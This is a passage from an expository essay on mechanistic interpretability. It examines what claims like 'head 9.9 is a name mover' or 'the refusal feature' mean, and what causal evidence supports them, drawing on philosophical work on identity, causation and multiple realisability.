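# Whether identifying model components with functions supports causal claims

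## What does it mean to identify a model component with a function?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines and alters the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but training sets the network's numerical weights, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the resulting parts do. They often report their findings in short statements, such as that one part of a language model is an "induction head", that another is a "name mover", or that a certain pattern of activity is the feature for refusing requests. Each statement identifies a component with a function. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out, and its function is the job it supposedly does.

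Someone who believes that a pattern is the model's refusal feature will expect refusals to stop when they suppress it, and may build a monitor around it. Whether the evidence supports those expectations depends on what "the model's refusal feature" means. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour as much weaker than evidence that pins down the mechanism behind it. Either kind of evidence can be the basis for calling a pattern the refusal feature.

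### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

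The attention and MLP parts of a layer each compute an update and add it to the vector, rather than overwriting it. If h is the vector before a layer, the layer computes a = Attn(h), then m = MLP(h + a), and passes on h + a + m. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

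An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and its output is exactly the sum of theirs. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that many interpretability experiments use, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. "Head 9.9" is head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the same layer. But later layers take the altered sum as input, so their contributions change too, and removing a head generally has effects beyond the loss of its own contribution.

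Two things about a head can vary separately: which positions it draws on, and what it carries over from them. The output at position i is the sum, over positions j, of Aᵢⱼ · W · xⱼ. Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, the weight Aᵢⱼ says how strongly the head "attends" from i to j, and the learned matrix W fixes what the head copies. ("Attends", like "reads" and "writes", is the field's shorthand for arithmetic.)

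The induction head is the usual first example of a model component identified with a function. When token A reappears in a text where token B followed it earlier, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that attends to the right token and raises its logit on repeated sequences of random tokens.

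The natural small unit inside an MLP is the neuron. The MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and compresses the result. Each number in the longer list is one neuron's activation. The residual stream has no comparable unit. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore not special, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector φ in the same space, and the product φ·h measures how far the current activity h points in that direction.

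Researchers also turned to directions because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as unproved for large language models. They regard the broader idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

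A model's architecture specifies its heads and neurons but not its directions. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that finding a direction takes an additional tool, such as a classifier or a second network. The statement "this direction is the feature for X" is therefore true only if the direction is a real unit of the network's computation and X is the right name for it.

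### Tools for matching parts to functions

The simplest way to identify a component's function is to look at what activates it. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the component is most active, and look for what they have in common.

Probing starts with a property, such as whether a sentence is true. Researchers label texts for that property and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal activations. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction in activation space. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

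Ablation removes a component's contribution to see how the output changes. The experimenter may set the contribution to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. In activation patching, the choice of that other input determines what the test can detect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Components that change the answer carry information that differs between the two prompts. The test doesn't show which components carry information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

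Mueller and colleagues put ablation and patching under one formula, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value the component takes when the model runs normally, and z₂ is the value the experimenter replaces it with. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value rather than just observing it. An effect size depends on the choice of x, m and z₂, and a report that "the head matters" leaves out all three.

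Unlike ablation, which removes something from the model, steering adds a multiple of some direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. The experimenter observes how the text changes. Researchers have found a direction that can be used this way to make models more or less likely to refuse requests.

Sparse autoencoders answer the problem of where to get candidate directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few parts. An encoder E turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z = E(h), a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z, and training minimises

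‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises many or large entries in z, so most entries are zero for any given input. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the decoder, and these directions are usually called "features". One such dictionary for GPT-4 contains 16 million features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. A model is given the passages that most activate a feature and proposes a description, which scores well if a person or a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active.

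Researchers observe a model when they look at activating passages, train probes or label autoencoder features, and they intervene on it when they ablate, patch or steer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each method can support. A trained autoencoder provides a sparse description of the activations, which is not necessarily the only one. A high-scoring label separates the contexts in which a feature is active from those in which it is not, but does not confirm what the feature causes. An ablation gives causal evidence that this particular change alters the behaviour on the prompts tested, but does not show that the researcher has found the only place where the behaviour comes from.

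### Two orders of search

Researchers can start from a component and look for its function, or start from a function and look for the component that performs it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these strategies "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

The name mover heads came from a where-then-what search. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They first used a form of patching to find the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. They then examined those heads, hypothesized that they attend to a name and copy it, chose the label, and designed further tests of the copying. In this kind of search, researchers measure the effect first and propose a function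 later, and the proposed function still needs testing. Sharkey and colleagues describe all such functional descriptions as hypotheses until someone validates them, and complain that the field has commonly treated them as conclusions.

In the what-then-where strategy, researchers first propose an algorithm, then search the network for neurons or directions whose values track the algorithm's variables. To explain how a vision network recognises rectangles, for instance, they might propose that it detects edges, then right angles, then checks that there are four. In the standard test, they set a variable in the algorithm to the value it would have on a different input, patch the matching part of the network with its activation on that same input, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs agree. Plain probing is a weaker form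 of the strategy, in which researchers choose a concept and look for a matching direction without intervening.

A researcher who finds a component first and then names its function will reach for a familiar human concept, whether or not the network uses anything like it. Starting with a function instead means the researcher can only find what they thought to look for, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to try.

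### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says "Head 9.9 is a name mover" may mean any of four things, even if we set aside what "is" means, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is an effect claim, that changing the component changes a measured behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured how far GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one, a gap that averages 3.56 on their sentences. When they replaced head 9.9's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing other names, the gap shrank sharply. One can accept that the head has this effect without any view on what it computes.

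A role claim adds that the component computes or represents the thing named. For head 9.9, the role claim is that the head copies the names it attends to. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by passing names through the head's copying matrix. The same name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

A component can affect a model's output without performing the function those effects suggest. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head in Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, that looked like a good candidate for selecting the operation in clock-time arithmetic. Ablating it damaged performance, its activation contained readable information about the task, and restoring that activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. If the head carried the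 instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have pushed the model towards adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control patch between prompts that asked for the same computation produced a rise of 1.338. The activation therefore seems to carry the general context of the prompt and not the operation. Quirke adds that some untested component may still carry the operation.

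A uniqueness claim holds that the component is the mechanism of the behaviour and that no rival account fits equally well. Often only the word "the" conveys this claim, as in "the refusal direction". Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several structures involved in it. The claim would be false of head 9.9, because Wang and colleagues gave heads 9.6 and 10.0 the same name and found backup heads that take over the copying when the regular ones are removed. Olsson and colleagues grade the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning separately from the evidence that they account for most of it.

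A second, statistical sense of "identification" also involves uniqueness. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence, together with stated assumptions, allows only one answer. Suppose that the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether a model will refuse. As Joshi and colleagues point out, this does not identify the layer's causal effect on refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that causes both the activations and the refusal. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set. A team may therefore identify a head with a function, in the ordinary sense of asserting that one is the other, while the function remains unidentifiable in the statistical sense. It is safest to use "identification" for the assertion and "identifiability"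 for the statistical property.

The last is the explanatory claim that the model behaves as it does because the component has its role. On this reading, GPT-2 small answers "Mary" because head 9.9 copies names. This explanation can be incomplete even if the head has both the effect and the role attributed to it. Copying explains how a name gets from the sentence to the output, but a head that copies whatever name it attends to would copy "John" just as readily. According to Wang and colleagues, the model answers "Mary" rather than "John" because a different group of heads turns the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

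## What follows if a component and a function are identical?

The word "is" in "head 9.9 is a name mover" can have several meanings. The strongest is identity, which means that the head and the name mover are one thing with two names. Philosophers call this numerical identity to distinguish it from similarity. Two heads that both copy names are similar but not numerically identical.

If there is only one thing, then whatever is true of it is true of it under either name. This principle is the indiscernibility of identicals, a form of Leibniz's law:

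x = y → ∀F(Fx ↔ Fy)

If x is y, then for every property F, x has F exactly when y has it. Suppose h is some attention head. The law allows this inference:

1. h caused the output.
2. h is the name mover.
3. Therefore the name mover caused the output.

Lines 1 and 2 entail line 3, but only if line 2 is an identity. The word "the" in line 2 also implies that there is exactly one name mover. Wang and colleagues gave that name to three heads in GPT-2 small, so for that model the line would need a narrower phrase, such as "the higher-numbered name mover in layer 9".

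Line 3 is also weaker than it sounds, because it identifies the head by its function without implying that the head caused the output by performing that function. Similarly, if a researcher colours h red in her diagrams, it is true that the head she coloured red caused the output, but the colour played no part in causing it.

### Where substitution fails

Suppose you know who your brother is but not who the masked man across the room is. It doesn't follow that they are different people, because your brother may be wearing the mask. The phrase "you know who ... is" creates an opaque context, in which replacing one name with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false.

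This apparent counterexample to Leibniz's law instead contradicts a rule about words that people often confuse with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry separates the two. The law concerns things and their properties. Under the rule, two names for one thing can replace each other in any sentence without changing whether it is true. The rule is false because, for example, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but only "Hesperus" has eight letters.

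Different sentences break the rule for different reasons. The painter Barbarelli was nicknamed Giorgione, roughly "big George", and Giorgione was so called because of his size. Barbarelli was not so called because of his size, although he was the same man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* traces this failure to the word "so", which refers to whichever name comes before it. The same failure occurs in interpretability, where head 9.9 is so called because of its position in the network, but the name mover is not.

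Sentences about belief are harder to diagnose. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and would deny that Clark Kent can, though they are one man. Gottlob Frege proposed that after "believes that" a name stands for its sense, roughly the way it presents its bearer, rather than for the bearer itself. Philosophers still dispute this account, but they mostly agree that swapping the names at least seems to change whether the sentence is true.

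Claims about evidence are opaque in the same way, and they matter more here than claims about belief. Suppose h is in fact the name mover, and a patching experiment shows that h affects the output. It doesn't follow that the experiment shows the name mover affects the output. To show that, researchers also need evidence for line 2. A paper can therefore overstate its evidence by using the functional name throughout, even if all its statements about the head are true.

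### Causes and explanations

Replacing one description of an event with another seems to keep a true claim about what "caused" something true, but it can make a true claim about what "explains" something false. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, defended this difference in "Causal Relations" (1967). On his view, causation is a relation between two particular events, and it holds however we describe them. If a short circuit caused a fire, and the short circuit was the event the electrician most regretted, then the event the electrician most regretted caused the fire.

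The main alternative treats "caused" as a connective that joins two sentences, here "there was a short circuit" and "there was a fire", much as "and" could join them. Davidson argued that this leads to absurdity. He assumed that such a connective would allow two kinds of replacement: a name for another name of the same thing, and a sentence for a logically equivalent sentence. Now "there was a fire" is logically equivalent to

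{x : x = x and there was a fire} = {x : x = x}

because the class on the left contains everything if there was a fire and nothing if there wasn't. Suppose it is also true that Nero fiddled. Then {x : x = x and Nero fiddled} contains everything as well, so it names the same class and can take the place of the left-hand side. The new equation is logically equivalent to "Nero fiddled". By these steps the short circuit caused it to be the case that Nero fiddled, and any other truth would have done as well. Davidson concluded that ordinary causal statements don't join sentences at all.

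Davidson thought that explanations typically relate statements, so their wording matters. Someone might insist that a bridge collapsed not because a bolt gave way but because it gave way so suddenly. The bolt gave way only once, and it did so suddenly, so Davidson took such remarks as explanations in causal language. He replied similarly to the objection that striking a match is only part of the cause of its lighting, since the match must also be dry. The match that was struck was dry, so its striking was the striking of a dry match, and only the description was incomplete.

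A head h is an object, not an event, so "h caused the output" has to be short for something like "h's adding this vector to the residual stream, on this prompt, caused the output". If h is the name mover, then the name mover's adding the vector also caused the output, so a claim about h's effects stays true when "the name mover" replaces "h". The claim that the model gave its answer because h moves names is an explanation, and it needs separate support.

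Jaegwon Kim's theory of events gives a reason to doubt that causation is so independent of how events are described. In *Causes and Events*, he takes an event to be an object's having a property at a time, written [x, P, t]. He wanted causes to include something general as well as something particular, because necessary and sufficient conditions hold most naturally between properties. On this theory, [h, adds vector v, t] and [h, copies "Mary", t] are different events if adding v and copying "Mary" are different properties, and one might cause an output that the other does not. *Causation: Relation or Connective?* challenges Davidson differently, by defending a modal connective ("would cause") over his view of causation as a relation, though its author thinks Davidson's position is much less vulnerable than his opponents suppose.

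Kim's theory, like Davidson's, allows "h" to be replaced with "the name mover", since the replacement leaves the object, the property and the time unchanged. The theories differ over copying. If h's adding of v was its copying of "Mary", then on Davidson's theory the copying caused the output, though mentioning it may not explain the output. On Kim's theory, the copying may not have been the cause. On either theory, a researcher who has shown that h's adding v caused the output still has to show that the copying is what mattered before using it to explain the output.

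### What "is" can mean

In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are brain processes. Both meant more than that the two occur together, but they used "is" in different senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, Place had in mind the "is" of "this table is an old packing case", which concerns what a thing is made of. Smart meant strict identity and accepted what follows from it by Leibniz's law: if a sensation is a brain process, and the process is between someone's ears, then the sensation is between their ears too.

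Statements about model components can have any of these meanings, and two more. "Is" may attribute a property, as in "this head is sparse in its attention", or assign a component to a role. A role is a job that we define by its causes and effects, and its occupant is whatever does the job.

| Reading of "is" | Example | Location and weights | Effects | History, and what it could survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
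| Identity | "Head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer" | Carry over | Carry over | Carry over |
| Having a property | "Head 9.9 is a copier" | No second thing to carry them to | Only what is true of every copier applies to the head | Only what is true of every copier applies to the head |
| Occupying a role | "Head 9.9 is what does the name moving" | Carry over to the occupant, not to the role | Carry over to the occupant, not to the role | Carry over to the occupant; the role can outlast it |
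| Being made of | "The circuit is these heads" | Carry over | Carry over for the heads taken together, not for each one | Need not carry over |
| Going together | "This feature is sarcasm", meaning that it is active on sarcastic text | Do not carry over | Do not carry over | Do not carry over |

A table made from a packing case has the same location and weight as the case, but the case existed first. A circuit can differ from its parts in a similar way. If researchers remove one of the regular heads and a backup head takes over, we may well want to call it the same circuit, but the set of heads has changed.

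Perfect correlation also doesn't show that one thing has the other's effects. David Lewis gave the example of a "power on" light. The light may be lit whenever the motor runs, but the current drives the motor. If a researcher knows only which texts activate a sparse autoencoder feature, the feature could be a cause, like the current, or merely a correlate, like the light.

The sentence "head 9.9 is a name mover" appears to attribute a property or a role to the head, because it uses "a" where an identity statement would use "the" or a proper name. It can be read as an identity statement only by equating head 9.9 with whatever occupies the role.

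### From a role to its occupant

Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, concluded that experiences are brain states, and illustrated the reasoning with a combination lock for a bicycle chain. The lock is unlocked when it is in whatever state is typically caused by setting the combination and typically lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Anyone can know this without looking inside. Inside is a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. Alignment of the slots therefore has the causes and effects that define being unlocked, so for these locks, being unlocked and having the slots aligned are the same state.

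Lewis argued that experiences work in the same way. What makes a state pain, for example, is its typical causes, such as injury, and its typical effects, such as wincing. If a brain state has those causes and effects, it is the pain. With an attention head in place of the brain state, the argument runs:

1. The name mover = the occupant of role R (by the definition of "name mover").
2. h = the occupant of role R (by experiment).
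3. Therefore the name mover = h.

Role R might be attending to earlier names in the text and raising the probability of the name attended to. The argument is valid, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other.

Lewis contrasted this with a more common picture of scientific identifications. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, Smart held that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and the view that experiences are idle by-products of the brain. He recommended the identity because it was simpler. Lewis later objected, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), that a good enough theory of the brain would imply the identity, so nobody would have to adopt it for simplicity. Lewis's picture suits name movers better than Smart's, since experiments can provide direct evidence about line 2.

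But it also means that the causal evidence has to come first. Wang and colleagues' patching and copying results for head 9.9 are evidence for line 2. Line 3 follows from line 2 and a definition, so it can't add support for line 2. It would be circular to argue that the head must affect the answer because it is the name mover if it was called the name mover partly because it affects the answer.

An established identity can still be useful. If another team has studied "the head that most raises repeated names" in the same model, and that head turns out to be h, both sets of results are about the same component. Scientists also adopt identities as hypotheses to see what else they would predict. The new support comes from the other team's results in the first case and from successful predictions in the second.

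In 1966 Lewis conceded that science was far from showing his own version of line 2, that neural states occupy the roles of experiences. He argued for it by elimination instead. Physical effects, such as wincing, have physical explanations if they have any, so whatever causes them in the way pain does must be physical, and no physical candidate other than neural states was plausible.

Elimination establishes much less in interpretability. A language model's output depends entirely on its input, its weights and any random choices made in sampling, so something in the network must account for its preference for "Mary". But that could be any part of the network or any combination of parts, and there may be no part that performs the role as the researcher has described it.

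Lewis also allowed roles to refer to one another. The typical effects of one experience may include other experiences, so all of them have to be matched to physical states together. The roles in a circuit can also depend on one another. Suppose a researcher defines a name mover partly as a head whose attention is redirected by a second group of heads, and defines that second group partly by its effect on name movers. Evidence that the second group does something else would then count against both labels. Patching one head in isolation tests only part of such a definition.

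### Names and wishful thinking

Researchers can easily give a component a functional name and treat line 2 as settled. Drew McDermott complained about an older form of this habit in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). AI researchers were naming parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs would have, and he called these names "wishful mnemonics". In a review of the paper, Paine (2009) gives "theorem", "understand" and "is a" as examples.

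A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND will find it easy to believe that the program understands. McDermott, quoted in Mitchell's (2021) *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing who still believed it. He applied the same test to programs that stored facts as links between labels. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) gives the example of a link recording that happiness is a state of mind. When the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the link becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which shows how little the program contained.

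Interpretability researchers are in a better position than McDermott's programmers, because they didn't write the parts they are naming and they usually run some tests before choosing a name. If head 9.9 were renamed "G0034", the results of Wang and colleagues would not change, including the head's effect on the logit gap and its copying. Readers would lose only what they had inferred from the English words alone, for instance that the head handles names in every kind of text, or that it does nothing else.

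Names that rest on less evidence do worse on this test. Naming Quirke's clock-arithmetic head "the operation selector" before the transfer test would have given people a reason to expect the transfer to work, based only on the name. Mitchell allows that terms like these can be shorthand that specialists recognize as such, but she thinks they can also shape how specialists regard their systems without their noticing.

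### When a different part fills the role

Lewis's conclusion about the lock held only "for these locks". Another lock might open with a magnet, and being unlocked would then be a different physical state. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and it divides identity theories into two kinds. Type identity equates each mental kind with a physical kind, so pain is the same kind of brain state wherever it occurs. Token identity requires only that each particular pain be some particular physical event. In *Mental Events*, Davidson defended token identity but denied that strict laws connect mental kinds with physical ones.

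Multiple realisability poses a problem for type identity. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, explains that type identity requires a one–one relation between experiences and brain states. If creatures with very different brains can have experiences like ours, the relation is one–many. Hill finds arguments on both sides and regards the question as unsettled.

There is less room for doubt about attention heads. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head only by what it does, so heads with different weights, at different positions, in different models can all meet the definition. Being an induction head therefore can't be identical to having one particular set of weights. The claim "In GPT-2 small, h is the occupant of this role" can be true, but only of that model. Because of the backup heads, it may hold only while the model is undamaged.

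This also limits what researchers can infer about other models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim argued that physicalists who accept multiple realisability must either deny that mental kinds are genuine properties that make a causal difference or identify those kinds with physical ones. A milder version of the worry applies here. If the induction heads of two models have only their job in common, finding out how one of them works or fails is weak evidence about the other. They may have much more in common, since similar training could produce similar mechanisms, but researchers would have to establish that by comparing the heads rather than inferring it from the shared name.

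Saul Kripke's work on necessity seems at first to conflict with the idea that an identity could hold in one model and fail in the next. Kripke held that proper names are rigid designators, meaning that a name refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to discuss. When we say that Jupiter might never have formed, we are talking about Jupiter and not about whatever else might have been the largest planet. Identities between rigid names are necessary if true, and the proof takes one step. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so c has the property of being necessarily identical to c. If c = d, then by Leibniz's law d has that property too:

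c = d, □(c = c) ⊢ □(c = d)

where □ means "necessarily". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the proof doesn't extend to most descriptions. "The number of planets" picks out a certain number as things are, and would have picked out another if the solar system had formed differently.

"The name mover" usually picks out whichever head performs that function, just as "the number of planets" picks out however many planets there are. A different head could have learned the function in training, so head 9.9 might not have been a name mover, even though it is necessarily identical to itself. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, could call mental states "contingently identical" to neural states for the same reason. He took a word like "pain" to pick out whatever state occupies the role, and a different state might have occupied it.

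Suppose that developers retrain a model and the copying moves from head h to head k. If "the name mover" is a description, it now refers to k. The statement that h was the name mover remains true of the old model, as do the causal findings about h, but none of them transfers to k. If the developers have been using "the name mover" as a proper name for h, the phrase still refers to h, which no longer moves names. They could easily use the phrase in both ways without noticing, because both uses referred to the same head before the retraining.

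The same confusion can affect a safety monitor. Engineers who build one around "the refusal feature" must specify a particular direction φ, and the monitor will keep measuring φ after retraining. If a different direction then controls refusal, the dashboard will still label the readings "refusal" even though they measure something else. Keeping the label accurate requires rerunning the experiments behind line 2 on the retrained model.

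## Can a mismatch between two descriptions refute an identification?

Leibniz's law also works in reverse. If x has a property that y lacks, then x and y are two different things:

Fx, ¬Fy ⊢ x ≠ y

One mismatch between x and y is enough to refute the claim that they are identical. But in practice, researchers compare findings about x from one set of experiments with findings about y from another. If the findings disagree, x and y may be different, or one set of findings may be wrong or incomplete. Many identifications also claim only that something fills a role. That thing can have other properties that the role doesn't require, so a mismatch refutes the claim only if the thing lacks a property that the role does require.

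### Identities as premises

Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, argue that scientists propose an identity between two things early and use it as a premise, rather than concluding it from correlations at the end, as a familiar picture of science has it. If seeing is the activity of a certain brain area, then whatever psychologists learn about seeing should be true of that activity, and whatever neuroscientists learn about the activity should be true of seeing. The two descriptions won't match at first. McCauley and Bechtel (2001), in *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory*, hold that scientists propose the identity because of these differences, since each one gives them something to test.

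Their main example is vision. By the late nineteenth century most researchers placed visual processing in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, but David Ferrier placed it further forward, in the angular gyrus. Everybody knew that seeing presents a spatially arranged field. In the Russo-Japanese War, a new type of bullet left some soldiers blind in only part of that field. Tatsuji Inouye matched the blind areas with the sites of the wounds and drew a map of the visual field on the occipital lobe. Recordings from the brains of cats and monkeys later supported the map, which was strong evidence against Ferrier's view.

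In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in V1, the area where the optic pathway first reaches the cortex. The cells responded to bars of light at particular angles. People see faces, colours and moving objects, so V1 could be doing only an early part of visual processing. Other researchers looked for the rest and found cells that respond to wavelength in an area they named V4, to direction of motion in V5, to shape in the temporal lobe and to location in the parietal lobe. Researchers went on to identify more than thirty visual areas. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin grouped many of these areas into two streams, one for what an object is and one for where it is. The psychologist Ulric Neisser then drew on the two streams for a new theory of perception, so the findings about the brain also changed the psychology.

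In this case, the mismatch refuted the claim that visual processing is what V1 does. Researchers responded by proposing more identities, each covering a smaller part of vision and a smaller part of the brain. The original identity was useful even though it was false, which partly justifies proposing it without believing it.

### The correlation objection

In 1966, Jaegwon Kim argued that any observation that confirms or refutes a mind–brain identity also confirms or refutes the corresponding correlation, so evidence can never favour the identity over the correlation. McCauley and Bechtel accept the logical point but think it overlooks what identities are for. A correlation between seeing and brain activity would itself need explaining, but nobody has to explain why a thing accompanies itself. An identity also lets evidence from one science count in another. If the normal activity of V4 is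 the processing of information about wavelength, then damage to V4 should disturb colour vision in particular ways. Scientists accept the identity if enough such predictions succeed, as they would any other hypothesis. McCauley and Bechtel add that this success wouldn't show that processing colour is V4's only function, or even its main one.

This argument answers the objection that identities serve no purpose, but it is less convincing as a reason to prefer an identity to a role claim. The role claim "V4 processes information about wavelength" also predicts that damage to V4 will disturb colour vision, without asserting an identity, so a successful prediction supports both claims.

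### Did the scientists claim identities?

Wright, Colombo and Beard (2017), in *HIT and brain reward function*, examined another case from the history of neuroscience, which they expected to support the theory. In 1953 James Olds aimed an electrode at one part of a rat's brain, but it ended up near the septal area instead. The rat behaved as though current from the electrode were a reward. Olds and Peter Milner then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a bar, and one rat pressed it up to 2,000 times an hour for 24 hours. Olds wrote about "pleasure centers" in *Scientific American*, and hundreds of studies followed.

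On Bechtel and McCauley's theory, someone should have proposed at this stage that pleasure is activity in a certain bundle of fibres. Wright and colleagues found no such proposal in the main reports. The scientists wrote instead that stimulation and reward were correlated, that reward had a location in the brain, and that certain structures produced it. Olds and Milner, for instance, thought they had "perhaps located a system" whose function was to produce a rewarding effect on behaviour.

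Researchers were still able to correct their theory of reward without an identity claim. In the 1960s, the leading theory was that noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, mediated reward. Experimenters later found that rats kept stimulating themselves when a drug blocked the production of noradrenaline but left dopamine intact. Drugs that blocked the action of dopamine did suppress the behaviour. Researchers rejected the noradrenaline theory because its prediction had failed, and a dopamine theory replaced it.

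Wright and colleagues then reread the theory's own examples. Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues had concluded that a brain region was "selectively involved" in perceiving faces, and McCauley had reported this as a proposed identity. Wright and colleagues think the word "identify" causes part of the confusion, because identifying the area that performs a task means finding it, not equating it with the task. Certain dopamine neurons fire in bursts, for example, but so do many other cells, so the bursting can't be identical with those neurons. Wright and colleagues argue that if "identity" has its strict sense, Bechtel and McCauley's theory doesn't describe what scientists do. If the word also covers correlation, location and causal role, the theory does describe what scientists do but is no longer about identity.

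The dilemma seems right about how scientists word their claims, though publications are imperfect evidence of how they reason, because a researcher could work from an identity without writing it down. Interpretability papers use similar wording. "Head 9.9 is a name mover" is also a claim about the head's role, so only the head's failure to do what defines a name mover would refute it.

### The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent

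In machine learning, the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent comes closer to a strict identity, although it concerns a process and not a component. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Olsson and colleagues trace this ability largely to induction heads. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a network, computes how the error on the training examples would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Finetuning applies the same method to a model that has already had its main training.

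For a linear model that predicts y as Wx, *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives one step of gradient descent on T examples as

ΔW = η Σₜ (yₜ − Wxₜ) xₜᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. Each example contributes its error multiplied by its input, and the contributions are added up.

An attention layer computes a sum of a similar form, if we simplify it by dropping softmax, the function that makes the attention weights add up to one. Each example i then has a key kᵢ, which determines how strongly the current position attends to it, and a value vᵢ, which is what the head carries over. If q is the query vector at the current position, the examples contribute

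Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀq) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The matrix in brackets acts on q just as a change ΔW in a layer's weights would. Dai, Sun and colleagues concluded from this in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) that in-context learning can be understood as implicit finetuning. They also compared the two on six classification tasks, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. With the examples in the prompt, the models correctly answered, on average, more than 85% of the questions that they got wrong without examples but right after finetuning.

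### The argument from order

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for a property that one process has and the other lacks, and chose sensitivity to the order of the examples. Their argument runs:

1. Suppose in-context learning is equivalent to some training algorithm. Then for any examples and any query, the model gives the same output with the examples in its prompt as it gives without them after the algorithm has trained it on them.
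2. If so, putting the examples in a different order must change both outputs by the same amount.
3. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference.
4. The order of the examples in a prompt does make a difference to a language model's output.
5. Therefore in-context learning is not equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

Step 2 follows from step 1 by subtraction. If the outputs are equal for each order, the differences between orders are equal too.

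A model with a single weight w illustrates step 3. The weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the two examples are x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 2. Full-batch gradient descent adds 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 2 × 2) to w, giving 0.6 whatever the order of the examples. Online gradient descent, which updates after every example, gives 0.52 if x = 1 comes first and 0.56 if x = 2 does. The argument therefore depends on which kind of gradient descent we mean.

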